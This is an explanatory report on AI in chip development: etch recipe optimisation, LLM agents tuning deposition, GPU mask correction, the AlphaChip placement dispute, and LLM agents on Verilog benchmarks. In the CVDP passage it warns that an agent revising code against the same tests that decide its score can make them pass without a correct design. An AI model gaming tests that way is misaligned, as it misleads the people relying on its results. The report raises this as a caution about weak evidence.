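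A recipe consisted of 11 settings, including gas flows, pressure, power and wafer temperature. For each recipe, a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, such as its width at the top and how much of the protective mask remained. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player who met every target for the least money won. Only about one in 35,000 random recipes met the targets.

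Six engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them finished after spending $105,000. The engineers usually tried four recipes per batch and changed only one or two settings at a time so they could explain each result. All of them got near the target quickly and then struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

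The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried recipe. The algorithm picks a recipe with a promising prediction or a high uncertainty, then updates the model with the result. Three such algorithms played 100 games each, starting from 32 random recipes and no knowledge of plasmas. They beat the best engineer in 13 of the 300 games. The researchers stopped all but one of the other games at $105,000. They let that one continue, and it met the target at $739,000.

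The researchers then had the best engineer start and an algorithm finish without further input from the engineer. The algorithm received the engineer's results so far and a narrower range of settings to search. When the engineer handed over very early, even the better algorithms kept the cost below $105,000 in fewer than half of their games. A later handover lowered the median total cost to $52,000 with the best algorithm. When the handover came even later, the total rose again because the engineer was paying for recipes that didn't help the algorithm much.

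The order matters because people and algorithms help at different stages of the search. At the start, nearly all recipes are useless, and someone who knows how pressure and gas flows affect a plasma can rule out most of them without testing them. Near the target, the settings interact, so a person who changes one or two at a time makes slow progress, while an algorithm can change all of them at once.

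The engineer's narrower search range was valuable in itself. Inside it, 0.27 percent of random recipes met the targets, about 90 times the share in the full range. The researchers estimated that random guessing inside that range would succeed within the engineer's budget 13 percent of the time, three times as often as the algorithms did when searching the full range on their own.

The rules somewhat favoured the humans. The algorithms had to beat the best of six engineers, and their recipes cost $2,000 each because they tried only one per batch, while an engineer who tried four per batch paid $1,250 per recipe. This handicap is much too small to explain a bill of $739,000, but it makes the $52,000 result more impressive.

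Players paid for wafers, measurements and machine time, but not for time spent thinking. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as the engineer would have saved no money unless it also chose better recipes. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) counts chip technology as entirely virtual work, but that definition leaves out physical trials, which were the game's entire cost.

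Better choices did halve the cost. If AI could halve the number of trials throughout process development, the cap on research input in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2.5 to 5. But halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time, since an engineer who waits for one result before choosing the next recipe may take longer than one who tests four at once.

### Language models and automated laboratories

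Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier. Language models have some of this knowledge because they learn chemistry and physics from their training text. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process optimization tasks*, tested them on atomic layer deposition (ALD), which grows a film about one layer of atoms at a time. The machine lets in a gas that sticks to the surface until no free sites remain, removes the excess, and lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. Once a dose is long enough to fill the surface, a longer one adds nothing, so the engineer has to find the shortest doses that come close to filling it.

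Yanguas-Gil, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, connected OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to a simulated reactor. The models requested trials, received the growth per cycle, and decided when to stop. Across five processes and two starting points, the median result was within 2 percent of the maximum growth. Most set-ups needed an average of 15 trials or fewer, about as many as human experimenters report in published work. A single hint, for example that the gas had a low vapour pressure, cut the average for one process from 21 trials to about 14.

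The models were less reliable than these averages suggest. On one slow process, the GPT-5 runs that started from a very short dose ended at an average of 86 percent of full growth. In some runs, the model recommended doses it had never tried.

The models did worst when Yanguas-Gil added a fault that made the film keep growing for as long as the gas flowed. They noticed it in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on how strong the fault was. Their written reasoning was largely sound, but when they missed the fault, they had generally tried only short doses, where the extra growth was hard to see. One very long dose would probably have exposed it, and making that check routinely is the kind of habit an apprentice learns from a master.

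Tuning two settings in ALD is much easier than tuning eleven in etching, and Yanguas-Gil saw no significant advantage over older automated methods for routine tuning. But the prompts deliberately contained little detail, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the results probably understate what is possible now.

Some researchers have automated real equipment, although not for leading-edge processors. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers used Bayesian optimisation to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor suited to power electronics. They extracted rules from the results for a person, who used them to adjust temperature, power and two gas flows by hand. After 58 runs, the person's films were nearly as good as the best ones from the automated search, so process knowledge can also pass from a machine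 to a person through written rules.

Work on photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, seems to be at an earlier stage. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a framework in which AI helps tune the material and the process together to reduce trial and error. The framework has not yet produced results.

### Calculating masks faster

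Computational lithography should be easier to speed up than etching because most of the work needs no wafers. Optical proximity correction (OPC), a standard way to compensate for optical distortion, divides the outline of each shape on the mask into short segments. The software simulates the printed pattern, measures how far each edge is from where it should be, and moves the segments to reduce the error. It then checks that mask makers can still produce the shapes, and repeats the process. The software has to do this for the trillions of shapes on a modern chip, and it needs many rounds because moving one segment changes the light that falls on its neighbours.

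In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026), Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues used Nvidia's cuLitho software to run OPC on the company's GPUs. They corrected 25 EUV layouts from IMEC, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, on average 57 times as fast as with ordinary processors. The researchers all work for Nvidia or IMEC, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in the result.

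Most of the gain came from faster computing. Earlier programmers had mainly moved the optical simulation to GPUs, but that simulation takes only about half the running time, so speeding it up could at most double the overall speed. Nvidia therefore rewrote the rest, including geometry calculations that are hard to split into parallel tasks. In their conclusion, the researchers say the calculation's building blocks became 50 to 1,500 times faster, but the figures they give for individual blocks range from 33 times for mask rule checks to 176 times for tracing and measuring the printed outlines. Together, these improvements made the whole calculation 34 times as fast.

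AI sped up the correction by a further factor of 1.7. The researchers trained a neural network on masks that had been through 16 rounds of correction, to predict roughly where the segments would end up. The ordinary software then starts from this prediction instead of the uncorrected layout and needs about half as many rounds. Halving the rounds didn't quite double the speed, presumably because some of the work is the same however many rounds there are. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the network, which the researchers consider a one-time task.

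The next table gives the speed relative to ordinary processors, which corrected the pattern only for perfect focus.

| Method | Correction for perfect focus only | Correction for three focus settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 34 times | 14 times |
| GPUs and neural network | 57 times | 24 times |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimated that the 57-fold speedup would cut the computing cost per layer by a factor of only 5.7 and power consumption by a factor of 13.

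They used some of the extra speed to make better masks. A scanner, the machine that projects the pattern, can't keep the whole wafer in perfect focus, so they also corrected the pattern for positions slightly above and below the plane of focus. This would take too long on ordinary processors. IMEC then printed real wafers using masks made with and without this extra correction. The correction widened the range of focus over which the pattern printed acceptably from 59 to 80 nm, and reduced the average error in the width of the printed features from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. In perfect focus, the two sets of masks did about equally well. The neural network only made the correction faster to calculate, since masks that started from its predictions were no more accurate than masks calculated without it.

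None of this made the features smaller. Both sets of masks had the same spacings between lines, 28 to 36 nm, and IMEC used the same scanner and resist for both. The smallest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a standard formula:

half the pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k₁ depends on the resist, the illumination and the mask. IMEC's scanner has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, so a pitch of 28 nm corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.34. In a single exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25, so the finest pitch this scanner can print is about 20 nm. Better masks can help a fab get closer to this limit, and may let it print a layer with one mask instead of two. To print a finer pitch, the fab needs several exposures or a different machine, such as a newer EUV scanner with an NA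 of 0.55.

Faster mask calculation could still shorten development, but how much depends on how long the other steps take. If a round of test wafers took three months, and mask calculation made up two weeks of that, reducing the calculation to a few hours would shorten the round by about 15 percent.

AI might save more time for the engineers who set up the correction. For each node and layer, they write an OPC recipe, which can contain tens of thousands of lines of local rules added to fix particular printing errors. The reasons for these rules are scattered across people, code and logs, which makes them a good example of the specialised knowledge that sceptics have in mind. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the job to a language model that had manuals and commercial lithography software, could test ten changes per layout, and kept notes on each result.

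On ten layouts of transistor gates, the largest edge error fell from an average of 18.3 nm to 5.4 nm. On ten wiring layouts, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7 nm. Bayesian optimisation with the same number of tests reached only 17.9 and 21.8 nm. A version of the language model without notes or earlier test results still reached 8.1 and 16.1 nm, so most of the improvement didn't depend on accumulated experience. Algorithms that started without prior knowledge also did badly in Lam's game, but in this experiment a language model could provide that knowledge without an engineer.

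The test was much easier than real recipe work, though. The layouts came from a free academic design kit for the 45 nm node, several generations behind the leading edge. On the gate layouts, the median error dropped to 8.4 nm after a single change, which suggests the starting recipe was easy to improve. Li and colleagues did not compare the model's results with an engineer's, and they calculated all the errors with lithography software rather than printing wafers.

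### Where simulation stops

Simulation works best where scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them. Software can predict the image that reaches the wafer fairly well because the behaviour of light is well understood. The resist is harder to simulate. According to the review *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, rigorous models of its chemistry are slow, so simplified ones are a practical alternative. For etching, manufacturers widely use models that are fitted to measurements and don't represent the underlying physics. *EPreNet* cites a neural network that predicted how far etching would shift the edges of a pattern, with an average error of just under 15 percent.

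Models of this kind can reduce the number of trials needed under conditions similar to those already measured. GlobalFoundries, for instance, supplements scarce measurements with simulated ones when it trains AI to control production, according to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026). The models are much less dependable for new gases or materials, which new nodes often require.

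Lam's simulator was more detailed but had a similar weakness. Its developers adjusted it until it qualitatively matched real etching data, and they accepted a variation of about 2 nm in its results to save computing time. The abstract of *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, an APS talk about the project, calls the virtual environment "not precisely predictive". That is good enough for comparing players, but an engineer would have to retune the winning recipe on a real machine. A simulator like this could replace much of the early search on wafers, but it would help less near the target, where the engineers in the game made the slowest progress and small errors in the model matter most.

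Rare defects are another reason to run wafers. An EUV exposure uses so few photons that whether a feature prints correctly depends partly on chance. IMEC's test produced about 1.5 million measurements of printed features. Even if each had covered a different feature and none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as two in a million. Koch and Patel reported a failure rate below one in a trillion for contacts and vias. A simulator could predict such a rate only if it modelled rare events correctly, and engineers would have to make an enormous number of features to check whether it did.

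## Experiments in chip layout

Layout work needs no test wafers, so an AI system can score huge numbers of layouts in software. The best-known attempt is a Google method, later called AlphaChip, that positions the largest components of a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that equalled or beat those of human engineers. Other researchers doubted this, and the dispute has continued for years.

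### Macro placement

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, each with its own job, such as controlling memory. A block can contain millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger ready-made components, mostly memory arrays. A list called the netlist records which components the wires must connect. In macro placement, an engineer or a program chooses a position for every macro so that none overlap and the standard cells and wires fit well around them.

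Nobody knows how good a placement is until software has placed the standard cells and routed the wires, which can take up to 72 hours. Placement programs therefore minimise a proxy cost, a quick estimate that usually combines wirelength, congestion and density. To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a connection has to join, and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

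half-perimeter wirelength = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For a connection between the points (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), this gives 3 + 5 = 8. The program adds up the estimates for all connections. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the connections would use in the busiest parts of the block, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

Macro placement is hard because the best position for each macro depends on where all the others are. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 groups of components can go onto a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 states in the game of Go. The number of possibilities alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a thousand numbers can be put in just as many orders and a computer sorts them in an instant.

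Engineers had several kinds of placement software before AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, treats components as electric charges that repel each other and moves them all at once.

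### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Each action places one macro in a grid cell, starting with the largest macro. Before each action, the program receives a description of the netlist, the macros placed so far and the next macro. A filter rules out cells where that macro wouldn't fit, and the program chooses one of the rest.

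After the last macro, a simpler method places the standard cells, which the software has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and pushes overlapping clusters apart. The program then receives its reward:

reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count. Every move before the last earns zero, so the program has to learn which of perhaps a hundred moves made the layout good or bad. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing a great many trials to learn.

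The number of trials is also why AlphaChip relies on a proxy. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) explains that reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, so scoring each one should ideally take milliseconds. If a commercial tool took a day to evaluate each layout, 100,000 evaluations in a row would take more than 270 years.

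A neural network processes the netlist as a graph, with components as points and connections as lines. It starts with a list of numbers for each component, such as its size and position. It then computes a list for each connection from the lists of the two components it joins, and replaces each component's list with the average of its connections' lists. After several rounds, a component's list also reflects its neighbours and their neighbours. The researchers first trained this network to predict the reward of 10,000 finished placements, then built it into the program that chooses positions.

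Google can also train AlphaChip on other blocks before giving it a new one, which it calls pre-training. For the main results in Nature, Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for 48 hours and then trained it on each new block for up to six hours. Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every block. If pre-training works well, a company's placement program should improve with every chip the company designs.

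### The results in Nature

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and with engineers who used a commercial tool, on five blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI accelerator. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is AlphaChip's and the second is the engineers'. Worst delay is how late the slowest signal arrives, and total delay adds up the lateness of all late signals. Lower figures are better throughout.

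| Block | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) | Power (W) | Wire (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 | 23.3 / 47.6 | 3.59 / 3.74 | 51.3 / 51.1 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 | 170 / 98.1 | 3.13 / 3.56 | 59.1 / 62.9 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 | 2.2 / 0.2 | 1.38 / 1.42 | 20.8 / 20.7 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 | 2.21 / 2.17 | 28.5 / 29.2 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 | 141 / 97.2 | 3.28 / 3.23 | 36.6 / 38.0 |

AlphaChip had the smaller worst delay on all five blocks, but the larger total delay on three of them. Over the five blocks together, its layouts used about 4 percent less power and 3 percent less wire, and most of the power saving came from block 2. The paper claims results "superior or comparable" to those of humans, but these figures support "comparable" better than "superior". The gain in speed would be much larger, since the paper says engineers needed months.

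RePlAce's layouts used the least wire, about 5 percent less than the engineers', but their slowest signals were up to 374 picoseconds late. A layout can use little wire in total and still be too slow if a few important wires are long.

The researchers hoped that chips designed by AI would speed up AI. The paper set off a debate on internet forums in 2021 about how much it had changed the outlook.

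### The first attempts to reproduce it

Google released code in January 2022 but kept the TPU blocks secret, and it provided some parts of the code only as compiled programs that outsiders couldn't read. A group led by Andrew Kahng at UC San Diego reconstructed these parts and tested the method on public processor designs. In the group's first study, presented at a conference in 2023, both simulated annealing and a commercial tool did better than Google's method. Kahng has a stake in the outcome, because he was also the senior researcher behind RePlAce.

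Igor Markov, a specialist in placement, drew on that study and an unpublished one from inside Google in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024). He argued that the method had handicaps that no amount of training would remove. A program that places macros one by one can't later swap two of them, as annealing can. Restricting macros to a coarse grid also spreads them apart. On one old IBM circuit, the wirelength was 44.1 with reinforcement learning and 27.5 with RePlAce.

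He also criticised the comparisons in the Nature paper. It did not describe the engineers' experience or how much time they spent, and its six-hour figure excluded the 48 hours of pre-training. It gave power and timing figures for RePlAce but not for annealing. He thought five blocks were too few for measurements as noisy as delay.

Kahng's group later trained AlphaChip nine times on the same small processor, and the total delay varied from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Several of the differences in the Nature table could therefore be due to chance. AlphaChip's results for worst delay are harder to attribute to chance, because it beat the engineers on all five blocks, and a method no better than them would do that only about once in 32 tries.

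In the unpublished study, a second team of Google researchers claimed that well-implemented annealing beat reinforcement learning. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replies that a Google committee refused to approve the study because its experiments didn't support its conclusions. The paper adds that Markov had helped write the study without saying so in his article, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. It also denies Markov's allegation of scientific misconduct.

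Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while its editors investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original researchers, and Google released a pre-trained version of the program under the name AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov objected that the addendum gave results for only one more secret block. He also pointed out that Google hadn't disclosed the pre-training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether it included a test circuit.

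### Google's objections and the second test

Goldie and colleagues said that Kahng's group hadn't run the method described in Nature. They considered the lack of pre-training the worst mistake, and compared it to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. They reported that on Ariane, a small public processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in six hours with pre-training. They also objected to the small amount of computing power, the short training and the old manufacturing processes.

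Kahng's group then repeated its study with changes that addressed each objection. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the new experiments and was accepted by a peer-reviewed journal in December 2025. In the next table, collectors are the parallel programs that try out placements for AlphaChip to learn from.

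| | Nature paper | First study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds | Not comparable | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues kept eight GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended this in a later paper. The same paper indicated that additional collectors speed up training without improving the result. Cheng and colleagues got a proxy cost of 0.761 on a 7 nm version of Ariane, the one TPU-era test case that Google has made public. This was slightly better than the 0.787 from Google's runs, which makes it unlikely that they ran the program badly.

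Annealing reached 0.750 on that case, and its layout had 14 percent less estimated wire length. The study also tested three public processors, each in three manufacturing processes, and used commercial software to complete every layout. The next table shows the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an academic imitation of a 7 nm process.

| Method | Wire (m) | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) | Running time |
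|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 201 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 120 | 425 | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 96 | 590 | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 | 111 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| Human engineers | 6.5 | 89 | 357 | under 12 hours |

The target was a clock tick of 850 picoseconds. A worst delay of 201 picoseconds would lengthen the tick to 1,051, while the engineers' layout would need only 939. Without further improvements to either layout, the engineers' version could run about 12 percent faster.

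BlackParrot was one of AlphaChip's worst cases. On the 7 nm academic version of Ariane, AlphaChip's layout had 14 percent less wire than the engineers' but more total delay. AlphaChip had a lower total delay than annealing in six of the nine combinations of processor and process. But annealing had shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, and Cadence's placer had the shortest wires of all in eight. On the two larger processors, the engineers did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

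AlphaChip used far more computing than the other methods. For the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, Cheng and colleagues estimate that it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's placer. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. The cost matters less than AlphaChip's failure to produce better layouts, since a company making thousands of chips would pay $2,100 for an improvement.

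Goldie and colleagues had also said it was unfair to compare AlphaChip with newer commercial software, whose developers might have copied their ideas. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried the 2019 version of Cadence's placer on the 7 nm academic version of Ariane. The resulting layout had 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's but a higher total delay.

Pre-training made less difference than Google had reported. On Ariane, AlphaChip took about as long to find a good layout with pre-training as without. Pre-training did help on an enlarged version with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed completely. Even there, annealing found a layout with 12 percent less estimated wire than AlphaChip's, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

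### Why a better score can mean a worse chip

On the 7 nm BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout had a lower proxy cost than the engineers' (0.91 versus 1.19), but the engineers' finished layout was better on every measure in the table. The proxy cost in these tests was wirelength plus half the density plus half the congestion. Wirelength made up about 7 percent of AlphaChip's proxy cost, so the program could reduce the total more by spreading components out than by shortening wires. Engineers often pack macros closely together, which raises density but leaves open space for the standard cells.

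Cheng and colleagues completed 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane to check how well the proxy cost predicts the finished result. Their correlations imply that, of two of these layouts picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires about 70 percent of the time. It has the smaller worst delay about 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

Google's researchers see this as a smaller problem. Goldie and colleagues note that language models also train on a goal, predicting the next word, that is only loosely related to what people want from them. They also object that the first study looked only at layouts with low proxy costs. This is a fair point, because a measure can separate bad layouts from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones. But a program meant to beat experts has to tell good layouts from excellent ones. *Delving into Macro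 Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by some of the Nature researchers, found that simplifications such as grouping standard cells did little harm to the feedback, but that doesn't help if the proxy leaves out timing.

### What is settled and what isn't

The public evidence is now fairly clear that, even with Google's pre-trained model, the released AlphaChip doesn't beat good annealing or a leading commercial placer overall on open designs, and that it needs much more computing. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the Nature claims.

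Google's strongest evidence concerns its own chips and remains unpublished. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study from May 2020 in which the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Goldie and colleagues say software licences forbid them to publish the comparison with the commercial tools.

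Both sets of results could be correct. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, and that training may carry over much better to new TPU blocks than to an unrelated processor. Google's engineers could also have adjusted the proxy to their own manufacturing process. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to adapt to new designs and nodes as a general obstacle for AI in layout. It also reports "some success" with reinforcement learning in macro placement.

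A decisive test would need a few dozen recent blocks that came from several companies, used a leading-edge process, and weren't in any program's training data. A neutral organisation could hold the designs so that companies wouldn't have to publish them. It would give AlphaChip, annealing, current commercial placers and experienced engineers the same netlists and deadline, and report how much computing each used, including for pre-training. It would run each program several times, complete every layout with the same software, and have engineers compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. It should also pre-train one copy of AlphaChip on each company's older blocks and another on unrelated blocks, to test whether AlphaChip learns from experience.

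### Use in Google's chips

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in products since 2020. Goldie and colleagues count 10 blocks laid out by AlphaChip in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in its successor Trillium, plus seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. A chip has dozens of blocks, so AlphaChip laid out only some of them. Within those blocks it positioned only the macros, while other software placed the standard cells and routed the wires.

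They also claim that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, but don't publish the underlying measurements. In 2024 a senior vice-president of the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek announced that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up development of its most advanced chips.

Google's use of AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs is good evidence that the layouts were usable. Goldie and colleagues say they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, and they find it absurd to suggest that Google would put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar project to defend a paper. Google's use of the layouts is weaker evidence that AlphaChip was better than the alternatives, because nobody outside Google knows what the best commercial tool would have produced for the same blocks. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that works on AI for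 chip design.

### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have proposed many other learned placers since 2021, but most are hard to compare with what chip companies use. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that completing every layout during training would take too much computation, so these programs commonly optimise only half-perimeter wirelength. Many papers also test on old contest circuits. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses AI models that can interpret images, still includes IBM circuits from a 2004 benchmark suite and circuits from a 2005 contest, some with fewer than 70 macros.

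Several newer tests measure the finished layout instead. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) introduces a benchmark of eight open designs that varies only the macro placement, so any difference after routing must come from that placement. It uses only free software, and anyone can repeat it. *Re²MaP* (2025) compares older and learned placers on seven designs after routing, though it gave the learned ones only about eight hours of training per design. MaskRegulate, one of those learned placers, refines a placement step by step to improve the power, performance and area of the finished layout, according to *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026).

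*MAGE* (2026) comes closest to industrial practice. Its AI agent uses images of the layout and written design knowledge. The paper compares the agent with two commercial placers by completing every layout in Cadence's software, and also scores how closely each placement resembles an engineer's.

However, these benchmarks can't settle the dispute about TPUs. The PlaceReasoner and Re²MaP designs use a 45 nm academic process, so Google's objection about old technology applies to them. In leading-edge processes, fabs often print one layer in several exposures, which makes wiring congestion appear at lower densities. Goldie and colleagues say they know of no open benchmark for such processes, and Chen and colleagues recommend funding more benchmarks and contests.

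### What better layout can yield

Better placement shortens wires, so signals arrive sooner and the chip uses less power. Power use falls much less than wire length, because the transistors also consume power. On the 12 nm version of BlackParrot, the layout by Cadence's placer had 34 percent less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5 percent less power. On the largest of the three processors, it had 14 percent less wire and used 8 percent less power. Even replacing a mediocre placement with a good one therefore saves only a fraction of the power that TSMC promises N2 will save, and a company that already has good layouts would gain less.

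Faster iteration could matter more. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that architects can't compare many designs if each one takes months to lay out. If software placed the macros overnight, architects could try several arrangements of memory and arithmetic units and keep the best. That would improve the architecture itself, which layout alone can't do. Cadence's placer already needs less than an hour for a design like BlackParrot, though, so macro placement may no longer be the bottleneck. Completing and checking the rest of the layout still takes much longer.

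The manufacturing process fixes the size of a chip's components, and a placement program only arranges them, so gains from better placement add to those from a new process node. These gains are limited, because even a perfect layout needs some wire.

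## Tests of AI agents on logic design and verification

Before software can place a chip's components, somebody has to design the logic by writing RTL code. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models can write, repair and check this code. Most of the newer tests use agents, language models that can run programs, read the output and try again.

### Why logic design suits language models, and why it is hard

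RTL is text that looks much like software, usually written in the language Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. An agent can also get quick feedback from simulation, synthesis and timing analysis (which finds signals that arrive too late). For fairly small designs, *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives times of seconds for a simulation, minutes for synthesis and timing analysis, and tens of minutes for an attempt at placement and routing.

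Language models have much less RTL than software to learn from. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard collections of code contain 100 to 1,000 times fewer Verilog and SystemVerilog files than Python files. Companies keep most good designs secret. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers also rely on specifications, bug reports and tool logs, which companies rarely share. Some knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, such as why a team exempted a signal from a timing rule. Sceptics describe the same obstacle in etching.

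Specifications are often ambiguous too. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput". It could mean that a circuit must pass on one item per clock tick, keep up on average when data arrive in bursts, or respond within a fixed time even when the next circuit is busy. Each meaning requires different code. Igor Markov, the placement specialist who criticised AlphaChip, warned in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that asking for the best chip without defining "best" leads to a game of whack-a-mole. But he also said that AI already helps turn informal descriptions of a chip's power wiring into formal ones, cutting the work from a couple of days to a couple of hours.

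### From single modules to real projects

In the simplest tests, a model writes one module, a self-contained piece of RTL. In VerilogEval, which dates from 2023, the model works from a written description, and a simulator compares the code's behaviour with that of a correct version. The score is the share of problems solved. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* reported in June 2026 that HORIZON, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, had solved every VerilogEval problem.

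*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* introduced CVDP, a harder benchmark of 783 problems, in June 2025. Engineers with more than four years of experience wrote the problems from scratch. The 13 categories include writing RTL, debugging it, and writing assertions, which are statements about a design that must always hold. At launch, the best models solved at most 34 percent of the code-generation problems. In May 2026, *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a list by the benchmark tracker Wizwand, showed GPT-5.5 at 44 percent in one code-generation category, with a single attempt per problem. The much older GPT-4o scores 39 percent on the same list, so newer models seem to have gained little when they can't revise their answers.

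HORIZON could revise its answers, and it reached 100 percent in all nine CVDP categories it attempted. It needed 82 rounds for code completion and 13 for debugging. Allowing revision is realistic, because engineers also revise their modules before fabrication. But if an agent gets its feedback from the same tests that decide the score, it can keep changing the code until they pass without getting the design right. A score of 100 percent after 82 rounds is therefore much weaker evidence of design ability than 100 percent on the first attempt. Some CVDP problems require an agent to run tools and edit files, and as late as March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reported no known earlier tests of agents on CVDP in this way.

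HWE-Bench tests agents on 417 hardware bugs from six open-source projects. Cui and colleagues found these bugs by searching more than 30,000 code changes for bug fixes that a simulator could check. The agent receives a bug report and the project's entire code, and has up to six hours to repair the bug. It succeeds if a test that failed on the original code now passes. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, repaired 70.7 percent of the bugs in April 2026. The next table breaks this result down.

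| Project | Type of design | Lines of code | Bugs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Security chip | 1,540,000 | 245 | 64.1% |
| Ibex | Small processor core | 551,000 | 35 | 91.4% |
| CVA6 | Processor core | 403,000 | 35 | 97.1% |
| Caliptra | Security block | 364,000 | 16 | 93.8% |
| XiangShan | High-performance processor | 117,000 | 54 | 68.5% |
| Rocket Chip | Generator for complete chips | 47,000 | 32 | 62.5% |

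Rocket Chip has the least code and the lowest score, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. More than 40 percent of its bugs concern how modules fit together, and these often show up in a different module from the one that causes them. In one case, a clock problem appeared in the memory that starts the processor. Most agents changed only that memory, but the correct fix involved five connected components.

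Agents also failed after finding the right place to make a repair. When two circuits exchange data, the sender signals that the data are valid and the receiver signals that it is ready to accept them. Agents sometimes corrected one side of this handshake but not the other. In OpenTitan, several agents repaired the RTL but did not update a separate file that describes the same registers. For 45 of the bugs, no model produced a working repair.

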